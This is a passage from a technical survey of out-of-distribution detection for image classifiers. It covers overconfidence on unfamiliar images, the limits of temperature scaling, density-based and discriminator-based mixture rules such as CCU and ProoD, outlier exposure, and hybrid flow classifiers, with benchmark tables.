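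A stricter version of the training also penalized the most confident prediction in a neighbourhood of each noise image. The network still reached 99.9% confidence on scaled-up noise, as the theorem implies, but the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes training on synthetic images that mix features from several classes, rather than on noise. Mean confidence fell from 84.2% to 13.2% on SVHN and from 86.0% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100, while the error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.8% to 7.5%. Training on mixed features therefore reduces confidence on similar photographs, such as those in CIFAR-100, more than training on noise does, but most of that confidence remains.

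### Measured confidence on unfamiliar images

The table lists the mean confidence, in per cent, of classifiers with ordinary training. SUN and Places contain photographs of scenes, notMNIST contains printed letters, and iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals.

| Source | Trained on | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016 | MNIST | – | Gaussian noise: 91 |
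| Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016 | MNIST | – | notMNIST: 92 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016 | CIFAR-10 | – | SUN: 72 |
| Hein and colleagues, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | SVHN: 80.0 |
| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | SVHN: 84.2 |
| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | Uniform noise: 87.5 |
| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-100 | 83.0 | SVHN: 48.3 |
| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | ImageNet | 79.7 | iNaturalist: 35.8 |
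| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | ImageNet | 79.7 | Places: 48.3 |

The problem persists on CIFAR-10, where the 2026 network is slightly more confident on images of house numbers than the 2018 one. The ImageNet averages are modest in absolute terms but high for a classifier that chooses among 1,000 classes, whose confidence could be as low as 0.1%.

In every row that lists both figures, the unfamiliar images have the lower average. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that confidence is misleading when read as a probability but still useful for ranking images. Their MNIST classifier had a mean confidence of 83% on uniform noise, yet confidence separated the noise from digits with an AUROC of 99%. Noise can get high confidence and still be separable because a good classifier's confidence on most familiar images is very close to 100%. A confidence of 97% is therefore low compared with most familiar images,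 even though someone reading it as a probability would accept the prediction.

On harder benchmarks, the ranking is much less reliable. A common test is to set the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measure what share of unfamiliar images also pass. With Tang and colleagues' ImageNet classifier, 53% of iNaturalist images and 72% of Places images passed. Li and colleagues tested fourteen ImageNet models, including transformers and recent convolutional networks, using confidence and three other scores computed from logits. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed.

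*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows the protocol of *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that compares nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet. Using an ImageNet classifier's confidence to detect unfamiliar images gives an AUROC of 80.0% on NINCO, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, and 57% of the unfamiliar images pass as familiar.

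A classifier can also have low confidence on familiar images. An ImageNet photograph may show several objects with different valid labels, and a good classifier should then divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues found that confidence and similar scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. The same scores were near chance at separating ImageNet images from pictures of striped textures, on which the models were as confident as on familiar images.

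Large vision-language models are also overconfident when answering questions about medical images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models from the InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL families. Every model's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy, and larger models were no better calibrated. These questions have correct answers, so the result is about ordinary errors in a specialized field, not about images that fit no class.

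### Why temperature scaling does not solve this

The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax. Raising T above 1 brings the class probabilities closer together. Dividing by T keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. The usual procedure chooses the T that minimizes cross-entropy on a fresh set of labelled examples (Mattei and Loureiro, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, 2026). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling the simplest of the remedies it compared and often the most effective.

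Those labelled examples come from the training distribution, so they contain no information about house numbers. Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier has an accuracy of 94.2% and a mean confidence of 98.0%, so its confidence should fall by about 4 percentage points. On SVHN its confidence is 84.2%, but it should be 10%, the minimum, because no class is correct. A temperature high enough to lower it that far would also flatten the predictions on most animals and vehicles. If images of a truck and a house number produce the same logits, they get the same confidence at every temperature.

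The theorem of Hein and colleagues also applies to classifiers with temperature scaling. In the example with two logits, a temperature of 2 halves the rate at which their difference grows. The confidence at a distance of 100 falls to 0.993, the value it had at 50 without scaling, but it still approaches 1 as the distance grows.

A fitted temperature can even make a classifier more confident in its mistakes on unfamiliar images. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures for two chest X-ray networks under two conditions on the CheXpert dataset. The networks were underconfident there, so all four temperatures were between 0.74 and 0.82. On X-rays from another dataset, MIMIC-CXR, these temperatures increased the networks' confidence in their wrong predictions in all four cases. Mattei and Loureiro point out that, in the extreme case where a classifier makes no errors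 on the calibration set, the best temperature is zero, which makes every prediction fully confident.

*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) measured the effect on heavily damaged copies of familiar images, which still have correct labels. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Classifier | Test images | Before scaling | After scaling |
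|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Clean | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Damaged | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Clean | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Damaged | 2.8 | 10.1 |

Temperature scaling improved both classifiers' calibration on clean images. On damaged images, it left the CIFAR-100 classifier badly calibrated and worsened the calibration of the ImageNet classifier, a transformer that had been well calibrated before scaling. The transformer was probably underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature would have raised its confidence on all images.

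Choosing a different architecture may improve calibration more than adjusting the model after training. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the architectures that were best calibrated on familiar data also tended to be best calibrated on shifted data. But this finding also concerns only altered images of known classes.

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, tried giving the network a second output, c, between 0 and 1. During training they replaced its class probabilities p with

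c · p + (1 − c) · (correct answer)

and added a penalty of −log c. The network can reduce its loss by lowering c where its own prediction would be wrong. The learned c detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary confidence in almost all their tests. But it learns from mistakes on training images, and once a network classifies all of those correctly, c loses much of its value. DeVries and Taylor had to make the training images harder to prevent this.

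### Likelihood against confidence

An image can get high likelihood from a density estimator and low confidence from a classifier, or the reverse. The table shows an image for each combination of likelihood and confidence, assuming a Glow model and a classifier both trained on CIFAR-10.

| Likelihood | Confidence | Image |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A house number |
| High | Low | A cat, blurred until it could as easily be a dog |
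| Low | High | Random noise |
| Low | Low | A cluttered scene with a cat and a dog, both half hidden |

The entries for house numbers and noise are based on measured averages. The blurred cat and the cluttered scene are illustrations, based on how image complexity affects likelihood and how ambiguity affects confidence. Both images could belong to CIFAR-10, so a familiar image can have low confidence or low likelihood. A sharp photograph of a truck among leaves may also have low likelihood, even though the classifier labels it correctly with high confidence.

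The density safeguard works as intended on random noise, which a likelihood threshold rejects however confident the classifier is. It fails on house numbers.

A classifier's confidence separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN far better than Glow's likelihood does. Hein and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.0% using confidence, and Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, obtained 95.8% with another ordinary classifier. Glow's likelihood reaches 6.4%, so replacing confidence with it would turn a fairly good ranking into a nearly reversed one.

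Hein and colleagues searched for the changes to noise images that most raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence, altering each pixel value by at most 0.3. The resulting images still looked like noise, but the classifier's mean confidence on them rounded to 100%, and the AUROC for detecting them by confidence fell to 3.5%.

Overconfidence doesn't require a bad density estimate, since classifiers are confident on random noise, to which density models correctly give low likelihood. Training a density model such as Glow alongside an ordinary classifier, or deleting it, doesn't change the classifier's logits. Neither model is trained on examples of what to reject, but their errors on house numbers otherwise have different causes. The density model gives these images high likelihood because their pixels are easy to predict, while the classifier is confident because of the features it computes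 from them.

A failed density model still affects which predictions a system accepts. Suppose a system receives 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 1,000 images of house numbers, and rejects any image below a likelihood threshold set to exclude the lowest-scoring 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs. It rejects about 50 photographs and almost no house numbers, so the share of house numbers among the accepted images rises from 50% to about 51%. An accurate density model would have removed the house numbers without changing any class probability. With the failed model, the classifier labels them with an average confidence of about 84%, the same as it would without a density model.

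## How a density term scales down confidence

A separate density model can be used to reject a classifier's prediction, but it can't change the classifier's confidence. Meinke and Hein instead built densities into the class probabilities, so that confidence falls as an image becomes less typical of the training data. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), compares two densities, one fitted to the training images and the other to images in general.

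### The mixture rule

Suppose that each input comes either from the training distribution ("in") or from some other distribution ("out"). The probability of class y is then an average over the two possibilities:

p(y | x) = p(in | x) · p(y | x, in) + p(out | x) · p(y | x, out)

The softmax output of an ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x, in). An image from the other distribution has nothing to do with the task, so Meinke and Hein set p(y | x, out) to 1/K for each of the K classes. Bayes' rule turns the two weights into densities. Let λ = p(out)/p(in) be the prior odds that an input is unfamiliar, and let r = p(x | in) / [λ · p(x | out)]. Then

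p(y | x) = [r · softmax(y | x) + 1/K] / (r + 1)

Suppose there are ten classes, the priors are equal (λ = 1) and the softmax confidence is 0.99. If the in-distribution density is ten times the out-distribution density, the final confidence is (10 × 0.99 + 0.1)/11 = 0.91. It falls to 0.55 if the densities are equal, and to 0.18 if the in-distribution density is a tenth of the out-distribution density.

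The rule never raises confidence. It also preserves the order of the classes, so adding it to a trained classifier does not change its accuracy. Unlike temperature scaling, it can assign different confidence to two images with identical logits, such as a truck and a house number.

### A worst-case argument for equal probabilities

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) derives a rule of the same form from a worst-case, or minimax, argument. The model assigns class probabilities to an unfamiliar input, and an opponent then chooses the true label to maximize the loss. Under cross-entropy, the opponent chooses the class with the lowest probability. With K classes, the lowest probability is at most 1/K and reaches that value only when all the probabilities are equal, so equal probabilities give the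 smallest worst-case loss. For ten classes, this loss is log 10, or 2.3 nats. A model that gives one class 0.99 and splits the remainder evenly has a worst-case loss of 6.8 nats.

The result holds for a broad family of scoring rules, including the Brier score, which measures squared error. On familiar inputs, the model should use its learned probabilities. Weighting the two cases by the probability that the input is familiar gives the mixture rule.

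The argument is deliberately pessimistic. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a CIFAR-10 classifier shown a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 could sensibly favour "truck" over the other classes. A house number has no correct label among the ten, so assigning each class a probability of 1/K only expresses that the classifier has no information. The argument also assumes a good estimate of p(in | x), which is the hard part for images.

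### Glow's likelihoods in the mixture rule

The following illustrative calculation applies the mixture rule to the average scores of the 2018 Glow trained on CIFAR-10, assuming equal priors and a softmax confidence of 0.99 on every image. For p(x | out), it uses the uniform distribution over all possible images, which Meinke and Hein describe as the maximally uninformative choice. That distribution scores 8 BPD on every image, so the density ratio in bits is 3,072 × (8 − Glow's BPD).

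| Image | Glow's BPD | Density ratio | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CIFAR-10 test image | 3.464 | 2^13,900 | 0.99 |
| Average SVHN image | 2.389 | 2^17,200 | 0.99 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 2^−23,900 | 0.10 |

The density term corrects the classifier's confidence on noise but leaves it unchanged on the house number, because Glow's density makes the house number look even more in-distribution than an average CIFAR-10 photograph.

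Changing the prior odds would make the problem worse. With λ = 2^15,500, confidence would drop to 0.10 on the average photograph but stay at 0.99 on the average house number.

The rule also changes confidence very abruptly in high dimensions. As the ratio falls from 2⁷ to 2⁻⁷, confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.11. For image densities, this 14-bit change amounts to less than 0.005 BPD.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) explain in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* why a uniform out-density is a poor choice. An exact density ranks images in the same order as an ideal discriminator (a two-class classifier) that separates training images from uniform noise. Learning to tell photographs from noise teaches a network little about telling animals from house numbers. In their tests, a discriminator trained to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise had an AUROC of 100% on noise, 71.2%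 on SVHN and only 35.1% on CelebA. They attribute such uneven results on real images to random fluctuation, because uniform sampling practically never produces a real image, so training on the noise doesn't constrain the discriminator's output on such images.

### Gaussian mixtures in place of a flow

Meinke and Hein knew of the inverted likelihoods and rejected flows and VAEs for CCU. They also wanted a mathematical guarantee, and they saw no direct way to control a flow's likelihood far from its training data. They chose Gaussian mixtures, which model images less well but have a simple formula:

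p(x | in) = Σ_k α_k · exp(−d(x, μ_k)² / 2σ_k²)

Each μ_k is the centre of one Gaussian, σ_k is its width, and α_k makes the density integrate to one. The distance d accounts for how much the training images vary in each direction of pixel space. A second mixture of the same form, with centres ν_l and widths θ_l, gives p(x | out). Each mixture has 100 Gaussians.

Fitting the second mixture requires examples of unfamiliar images, and Meinke and Hein used Tiny Images as a stand-in for all images. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) explains that if the second mixture matched the true density of unfamiliar inputs, using the ratio of the two densities as the score would miss the fewest unfamiliar inputs for any given rate of false alarms.

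They fit the classifier and both mixtures together by maximum likelihood. With λ set to 1, the training objective is the sum of two averages:

- over labelled training images, log p(correct class | x) + log p(x)
- over outlier images z, (1/K) Σ_k log p(k | z) + log p(z)

Here p(x) is the average of the two mixture densities, and the class probabilities follow the mixture rule. The classifier and the Gaussians therefore affect each other during training. The density terms are much larger than the classification terms, so Meinke and Hein gave the Gaussians a very small learning rate.

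Without the densities, this objective is ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled images plus a term that rewards equal class probabilities on the outliers. This is a form of outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* as a general way to train detectors on an auxiliary set of outliers. They found that it significantly improved detection on images and text, including detection of kinds of outlier absent from the training data.

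### Guarantees far from the data and within a ball

An ordinary ReLU network's confidence usually approaches 100% far from the training data. For any ε > 0, CCU's main theorem gives an explicit distance from the training images beyond which no class probability exceeds (1 + ε)/K, where K is the number of classes. The theorem requires every Gaussian in the out-distribution mixture to be wider than every Gaussian in the in-distribution mixture. During training, Meinke and Hein keep the out-distribution Gaussians at least twice as wide.

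One Gaussian of each kind, with a shared centre, shows why this works. If the widths are σ and 2σ, the density ratio at distance t from the centre, in d dimensions, is

2^d · exp(−3t² / 8σ²)

The exponential eventually outweighs the constant, regardless of the softmax confidence. In 3,072 dimensions, typical training points lie about 55σ from the centre. The ratio falls to 1 at 75.35σ, and beyond 75.43σ a ten-class classifier's confidence is at most 0.11.

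Real images have bounded pixel values, so a limit at infinite distance has little bearing on them. A second result bounds confidence throughout a ball of radius R around a chosen input x₀. Moving from x₀ to any other point in the ball brings each in-distribution centre at most R closer and takes each out-distribution centre at most R farther away. Putting these extreme distances into the two mixtures gives an upper bound on the ratio of in-distribution to out-distribution density, and therefore on confidence. The bound rises with R, so a simple search finds the largest ball on which it stays within a given cap. For ten classes and a cap of 0.11, the density ratio must stay below 1/89.

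#### Attacks on noise images

Meinke and Hein computed such balls around 200 uniform noise images, with the cap at 1.1 times the lowest possible confidence. They then searched each ball for the image on which a classifier was most confident, using 50 random starts of 500 steps each. They counted an attack as successful if the search found a confidence above the median for familiar test images. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in per cent. ACET is the stricter training method of Hein and colleagues, which penalizes the highest confidence found near each outlier.

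| Method | Test error | Successful attacks | AUROC on attacked noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified classifier | 5.6 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 4.7 | 100 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 6.1 | 0 | 99.9 |
| CCU | 5.8 | 0 | 100.0 |

Outlier exposure detects unaltered noise well but gives no protection in this test. The test's design favours CCU, because the balls are regions where CCU's formula caps its confidence.

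The density term that provides the guarantee also lowers confidence on some familiar images. CCU's confidence was below 11% on 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so the estimated densities were too low for about one test image in nineteen. None of the certified balls contained a training or test image, which suggests that guaranteeing low confidence inside them does not affect familiar images.

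### Gains from the outlier images

CCU and outlier exposure perform about equally well on ordinary unfamiliar images. The table gives Meinke and Hein's AUROCs in per cent, using each classifier's confidence as the score.

| Training set / unfamiliar images | Unmodified classifier | Outlier exposure | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 95.8 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
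| CIFAR-10 / uniform noise | 96.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 78.6 | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 78.8 | 93.5 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 / smoothed noise | 73.4 | 86.9 | 94.6 |

Outlier exposure uses no density, so the outlier images alone can account for nearly all of the improvement on photographs and house numbers. The Gaussian mixtures help somewhat on noise and provide the guarantee. The comparison doesn't include a CCU trained without outlier images, which would measure the density's contribution directly. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein later concluded in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021) that CCU has no advantage over outlier exposure except on data very far from the training distribution, such as uniform noise. They consider Gaussian mixtures too weak to give guarantees for images closer to the training data.

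Bitterwolf and colleagues' theory explains why the two methods perform so similarly. At any given x, the labels that outlier exposure trains on are a blend: true labels with probability p(in | x) and equal probabilities otherwise. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output matches the average label, which is

p(in | x) · p(y | x, in) + [1 − p(in | x)] / K

This is the same mixture rule that CCU uses, so outlier exposure trains a network toward the same function without computing a density. The two methods differ in regions where neither training set has any images, because no training data constrains the network's output there.

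#### The choice of outliers

The gain depends heavily on which outliers the network is trained on. Meinke and Hein took their outliers from Tiny Images, the collection that also supplied CIFAR-100's photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead used OpenImages, about nine million varied photographs that they shrank to 32 × 32 pixels. With OpenImages, outlier exposure raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 only from 89.6% to 90.0%, compared with a gain of eight points with Tiny Images. The networks and training details differed between the two studies, but most of the eight-point gain probably came from the resemblance between the outliers and the test images.

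Li and colleagues found other drawbacks when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a different set of outlier photographs. Detection improved on most datasets with unfamiliar classes but not on MNIST, whose digits look nothing like the outliers. On altered images of the familiar classes, accuracy was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training. Outlier exposure can cause such a loss because it changes the classifier's features, but applying the mixture rule to a finished classifier can't.

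Research in 2026 has questioned the use of equal probabilities as the training target. *AOE* (2026) argues that it shrinks the differences between class probabilities too aggressively, which reduces the margin between the confidence scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. The proposed method instead trains on the network's own prediction for the outlier, softened by a temperature T:

target = softmax(logits / T), with T > 1

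Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier 0.99 for one class and splits the rest evenly. With T = 4, the target for that class is 0.38, whereas an infinite T would give every class 0.10. The 0.38 target conflicts with the minimax argument, but the two have different aims. A wider margin helps to rank images, but 0.38 is still too high a confidence in a house number for someone who reads it as a probability.

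*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (November 2026) models familiar images and auxiliary outliers separately, as CCU does, but uses their features instead of their pixels. It learns one set of directions in which familiar images vary and another for the outliers. The method still depends on how well the auxiliary outliers represent the images the classifier will receive in use.

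### Discriminators in place of densities

The mixture rule needs only p(in | x), and a discriminator can estimate this directly from examples of both kinds. If its training is ideal, its output is

p(in | x) = p(x | in) p(in) / [p(x | in) p(in) + p(x | out) p(out)]

The discriminator's output ranks images in the same order as the ratio of the two densities. The discriminator only has to model how the two sets differ, not how thousands of pixels vary together.

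Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this on the background-model ratio of Ren and colleagues. Using the published code and settings, they obtained an AUROC of 12.6% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, whereas Ren and colleagues had reported 93.1%. A discriminator trained on the same task, telling CIFAR-10 images from copies with a tenth of their pixels randomly changed, reached 55.1%. Neither result is useful, so replacing densities with a discriminator doesn't make up for a poor choice of outliers.

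Discriminators did much better with OpenImages as the outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained some discriminators as separate networks and others as an extra output of the classifier, sharing all its earlier layers. The table gives AUROCs in per cent with CIFAR-10 as the training set.

| Score | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier's confidence | 93.5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
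| Outlier exposure's confidence | 98.5 | 99.9 | 90.0 |
| Separate discriminator | 96.4 | 95.9 | 58.6 |
| Separate discriminator and classifier, mixture rule | 98.2 | 95.7 | 89.6 |
| Shared discriminator | 98.8 | 99.8 | 68.3 |
| Shared discriminator and classifier, mixture rule | 98.6 | 99.7 | 89.8 |

The discriminators detect house numbers and faces as out-of-distribution but largely fail on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's more than they resemble shrunken OpenImages pictures. For separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, nearly all the useful information comes from the classifier's confidence. The mixture rule does well on all three datasets because it combines the discriminator's output with that confidence.

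Sharing layers also improved the classifier's features. Without the discriminator's output, its softmax confidence had a mean AUROC of 95.5% over seven unfamiliar datasets, compared with 91.9% for the ordinary classifier. When the training set was CIFAR-100, sharing made almost no difference to that score.

Another option is to give the classifier an extra class for outliers. *ContraMap* (2026) does this for robots that map their surroundings, using widely scattered noise as examples of the extra class. If the noise is uniform and the density of the data falls with distance, the probability of the extra class rises with distance from the data. Uniform noise provides much better outliers for maps than for photographs, because random points can cover a space of two or three dimensions but not one of 3,072.

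#### Discriminators with guarantees

A discriminator gives up the simple formula behind CCU's guarantees. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein restored them in a method called ProoD, which puts a specially trained discriminator into the mixture rule. Softmax confidence can't exceed 1, so within any neighbourhood of an image

confidence ≤ (K − 1)/K · [highest p(in | x) in the neighbourhood] + 1/K

With ten classes, if the discriminator's output is at most 0.2, the final confidence is at most 0.28, whatever the classifier outputs. Only the discriminator's output needs a guaranteed bound, so the classifier can have any architecture.

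The guarantee covers changes of up to 0.01 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. To obtain it, the method calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit of the discriminator could take under these changes. Training lowers the highest possible output on outlier images. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights. Far from the data, its hidden units usually grow without limit, so these weights drive p(in | x) to zero and the final confidence to 1/K.

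The table gives results in per cent for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with OpenImages as the training outliers. The guaranteed AUROC is a lower bound that holds for every alteration within the 0.01 limit. GOOD is an earlier method that computes guarantees for the classifier itself.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
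| GOOD | 87.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 72.6 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |

ProoD matches outlier exposure in accuracy and in ordinary detection, where no one attacks the images, but the AUROC it guarantees under attack is barely above chance. Its ordinary AUROC comes mainly from the classifier, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein also trained with outlier exposure. When an attack makes that classifier confident, the discriminator limits the combined confidence. ProoD also shifts the discriminator's odds towards "in-distribution" by a factor of about 20, since unfamiliar images should be rarer in use than in training. A larger shift tends to improve ordinary detection and weaken the guarantee.

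*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs no special discriminator. Its guarantees cover alterations up to a limited Euclidean length and apply to any classifier without further training. The paper reports an average improvement over earlier approaches of about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100 across its detection measures.

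### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar images

The mixture rule combines two kinds of doubt into one number. A final confidence of 0.55 can mean that the classifier is nearly certain of the class but the image is as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, or that the image is certainly familiar but two classes fit it almost equally well.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which confidence alone loses essential information. A classifier identifies which of K countries issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. Only one side differs between countries, so the correct output for the common side is 1/K for every country. If the training outliers are poker chips, their target is also 1/K. Confidence therefore can't separate the common side of a coin from a chip, although a discriminator would do so easily. Multiplying p(in | x) by the softmax confidence, without adding the 1/K term,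 gives a chip a score near zero and the common side of a coin a score near 1/K. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this product as the safest choice when nothing is known about future outliers.

*SCOD* (2024) derives the optimal rule for deciding which predictions to accept when a classifier will receive both out-of-distribution images and in-distribution images that are hard to classify. The rule computes the classifier's expected loss on the image, assuming the image is in-distribution, and separately computes the ratio of the out-distribution density to the in-distribution density. It rejects the image if a weighted sum of the two is too high. The weights depend on how serious the different errors are relative to one another, so no single confidence score can be optimal for every application.

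The ideal score in *Know When to Abstain* (2025) is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right divided by the density of inputs that it gets wrong. Among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. Examples of mistakes are easier to collect than examples of everything unfamiliar, but they provide little information about images of house numbers unless they include some.

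## Joint training of a classifier and a density model

A classifier and a density model can share most of their parameters. The hope is that features which have to describe the whole image will also tell the classifier when an image is unfamiliar. Training then maximizes a weighted sum of two terms over the labelled images:

average of [log p(y | x) + w · log p(x)]

With w = 0 this is ordinary classifier training, and with w = 1 it is maximum likelihood for images and labels together.

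The density term is much larger than the classification term. A CIFAR-10 label holds at most 3.3 bits, whereas the 2018 Glow uses about 10,640 bits to encode an image. At w = 1, predicting pixels slightly better therefore reduces the loss far more than getting the class right. This imbalance matters because the two terms share parameters, so the network has to trade one off against the other, and w sets their relative weight. With separate networks, both terms could reach their optimum at any positive w. A common choice is w = 1/D, where D is the number of pixel values, which turns the density term into an average per value. Glow's 3.464 BPD is 2.4 nats per value, close to the classification loss of 2.3 nats per image from guessing evenly among ten classes.

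Joint training doesn't automatically lower confidence where the density is low, because the class probabilities still come from a softmax and p(x) cancels out of them. The density can affect a prediction only if someone uses it to reject inputs, or if training on it changes the features and logits that produce the class probabilities.

### A linear classifier on top of a flow

In *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) put a linear classifier on top of Glow. The classifier computes its logits from the flow's noise vector z, so a single pass gives both the class probabilities and the exact density. The classifier and the density model share everything except the linear layer. Giving the density term a small weight w in training reduces how much the log-determinant rewards the flow for reacting strongly to small changes in the image. The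 researchers regard this as a way to make the classifier more robust.

The model rejects an image if its density is below a threshold, set at the lowest density of any training image minus an optional margin. For rejected images, it outputs the overall class frequencies instead of its own prediction. Above the threshold, density has no effect on confidence, whereas the mixture rule reduces confidence gradually as density falls.

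The table covers models trained on MNIST, with the printed letters of notMNIST as unfamiliar images, and models trained on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar images. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the classes when given unfamiliar images, after any rejections. It is zero when the model is completely certain and 2.30 nats when it gives all ten classes equal probability.

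| Training set | w | Test error, % | BPD, familiar | BPD, unfamiliar | Entropy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.67 | 81.80 | 87.74 | 0.130 |
| MNIST | 0.01/D | 0.73 | 1.83 | 5.84 | 2.300 |
| MNIST | 1/D | 2.22 | 1.26 | 6.13 | 2.300 |
| MNIST | 10/D | 4.01 | 1.25 | 6.17 | 2.300 |
| SVHN | 0 | 4.26 | 15.40 | 15.20 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | 0.1/D | 4.86 | 3.35 | 7.06 | 1.153 |
| SVHN | 1/D | 5.23 | 2.40 | 6.16 | 1.677 |
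| SVHN | 10/D | 7.27 | 2.23 | 7.03 | 2.143 |

Raising w, the weight on the density term, improves the density but lowers accuracy. With w = 0, the flow gives a useless density because it hasn't been trained to model images. On MNIST, a very small weight reduced the cross-entropy on familiar digits from 0.082 to 0.035, although the error rate rose slightly, which suggests fewer confident mistakes. On SVHN, the cross-entropy got worse at every weight.

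The entropies show that a good density ranking doesn't guarantee useful rejections. The rule evidently rejected almost every notMNIST letter. On CIFAR-10, with w = 0.1/D, the average likelihoods are far apart, but an entropy of 1.153 means the rule rejected at most about half the images. The threshold depends on the least likely training image, so one unusual house number may have set it very low.

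The experiment also doesn't test the known failure, because a plain Glow trained on SVHN already gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their rejection rule may fail when out-of-distribution images get higher likelihoods, and they regard this as a problem for all deep hybrid models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, later trained their own version of the model on CIFAR-10, and it gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. They also withheld four of the ten classes in each dataset from training and tried to detect them by density. The AUROC was 58.3% on CIFAR-10 and 55.9% on SVHN, so sharing parameters with a classifier had not made the flow sensitive to classes.

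### Classifiers built from class densities

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) tested a generative classifier, which classifies images by applying Bayes' rule to a separate density for each class. The model was a version of Glow in which each class has its own Gaussian in the space of z. Trained by maximum likelihood alone, it classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, at 3.47 BPD. Adding a classification loss, equivalent to w = 1/D, raised accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the score to 3.54 BPD, a loss of about 215 bits per image. Maximum likelihood alone would not favor this change, because a model that ignores the labels and guesses evenly among the ten classes loses only 3.3 bits.

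Even in an accurate generative classifier, a wrong label barely changes an image's log-likelihood. With ten classes, the correct class gets a probability of more than 99.999% if its log-likelihood is 14 nats higher than every other class's. An image's negative log-likelihood under this model is about 7,500 nats, and it varies between images by much more than 14. A likelihood threshold therefore can't separate images with correct labels from the same images with wrong ones.

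Fetaya and colleagues then blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. A good density model should give low likelihood to a half-and-half mixture of a ship and a dog. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two digits, and only 0.5% of pairs had no blend below the rejection threshold. On CIFAR-10, the blends had slightly higher average likelihoods than the real photographs, and none fell below a threshold that rejected 21% of real test images. Blending lowers contrast and blurs detail, so this is probably another case of density models giving simple images higher likelihood.

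To find out whether the classes or the pixels caused the difference, the team replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy stayed at 98%, but the blends now behaved as they had on CIFAR-10. The failure therefore comes from detail unrelated to the class, even when classification is easy.

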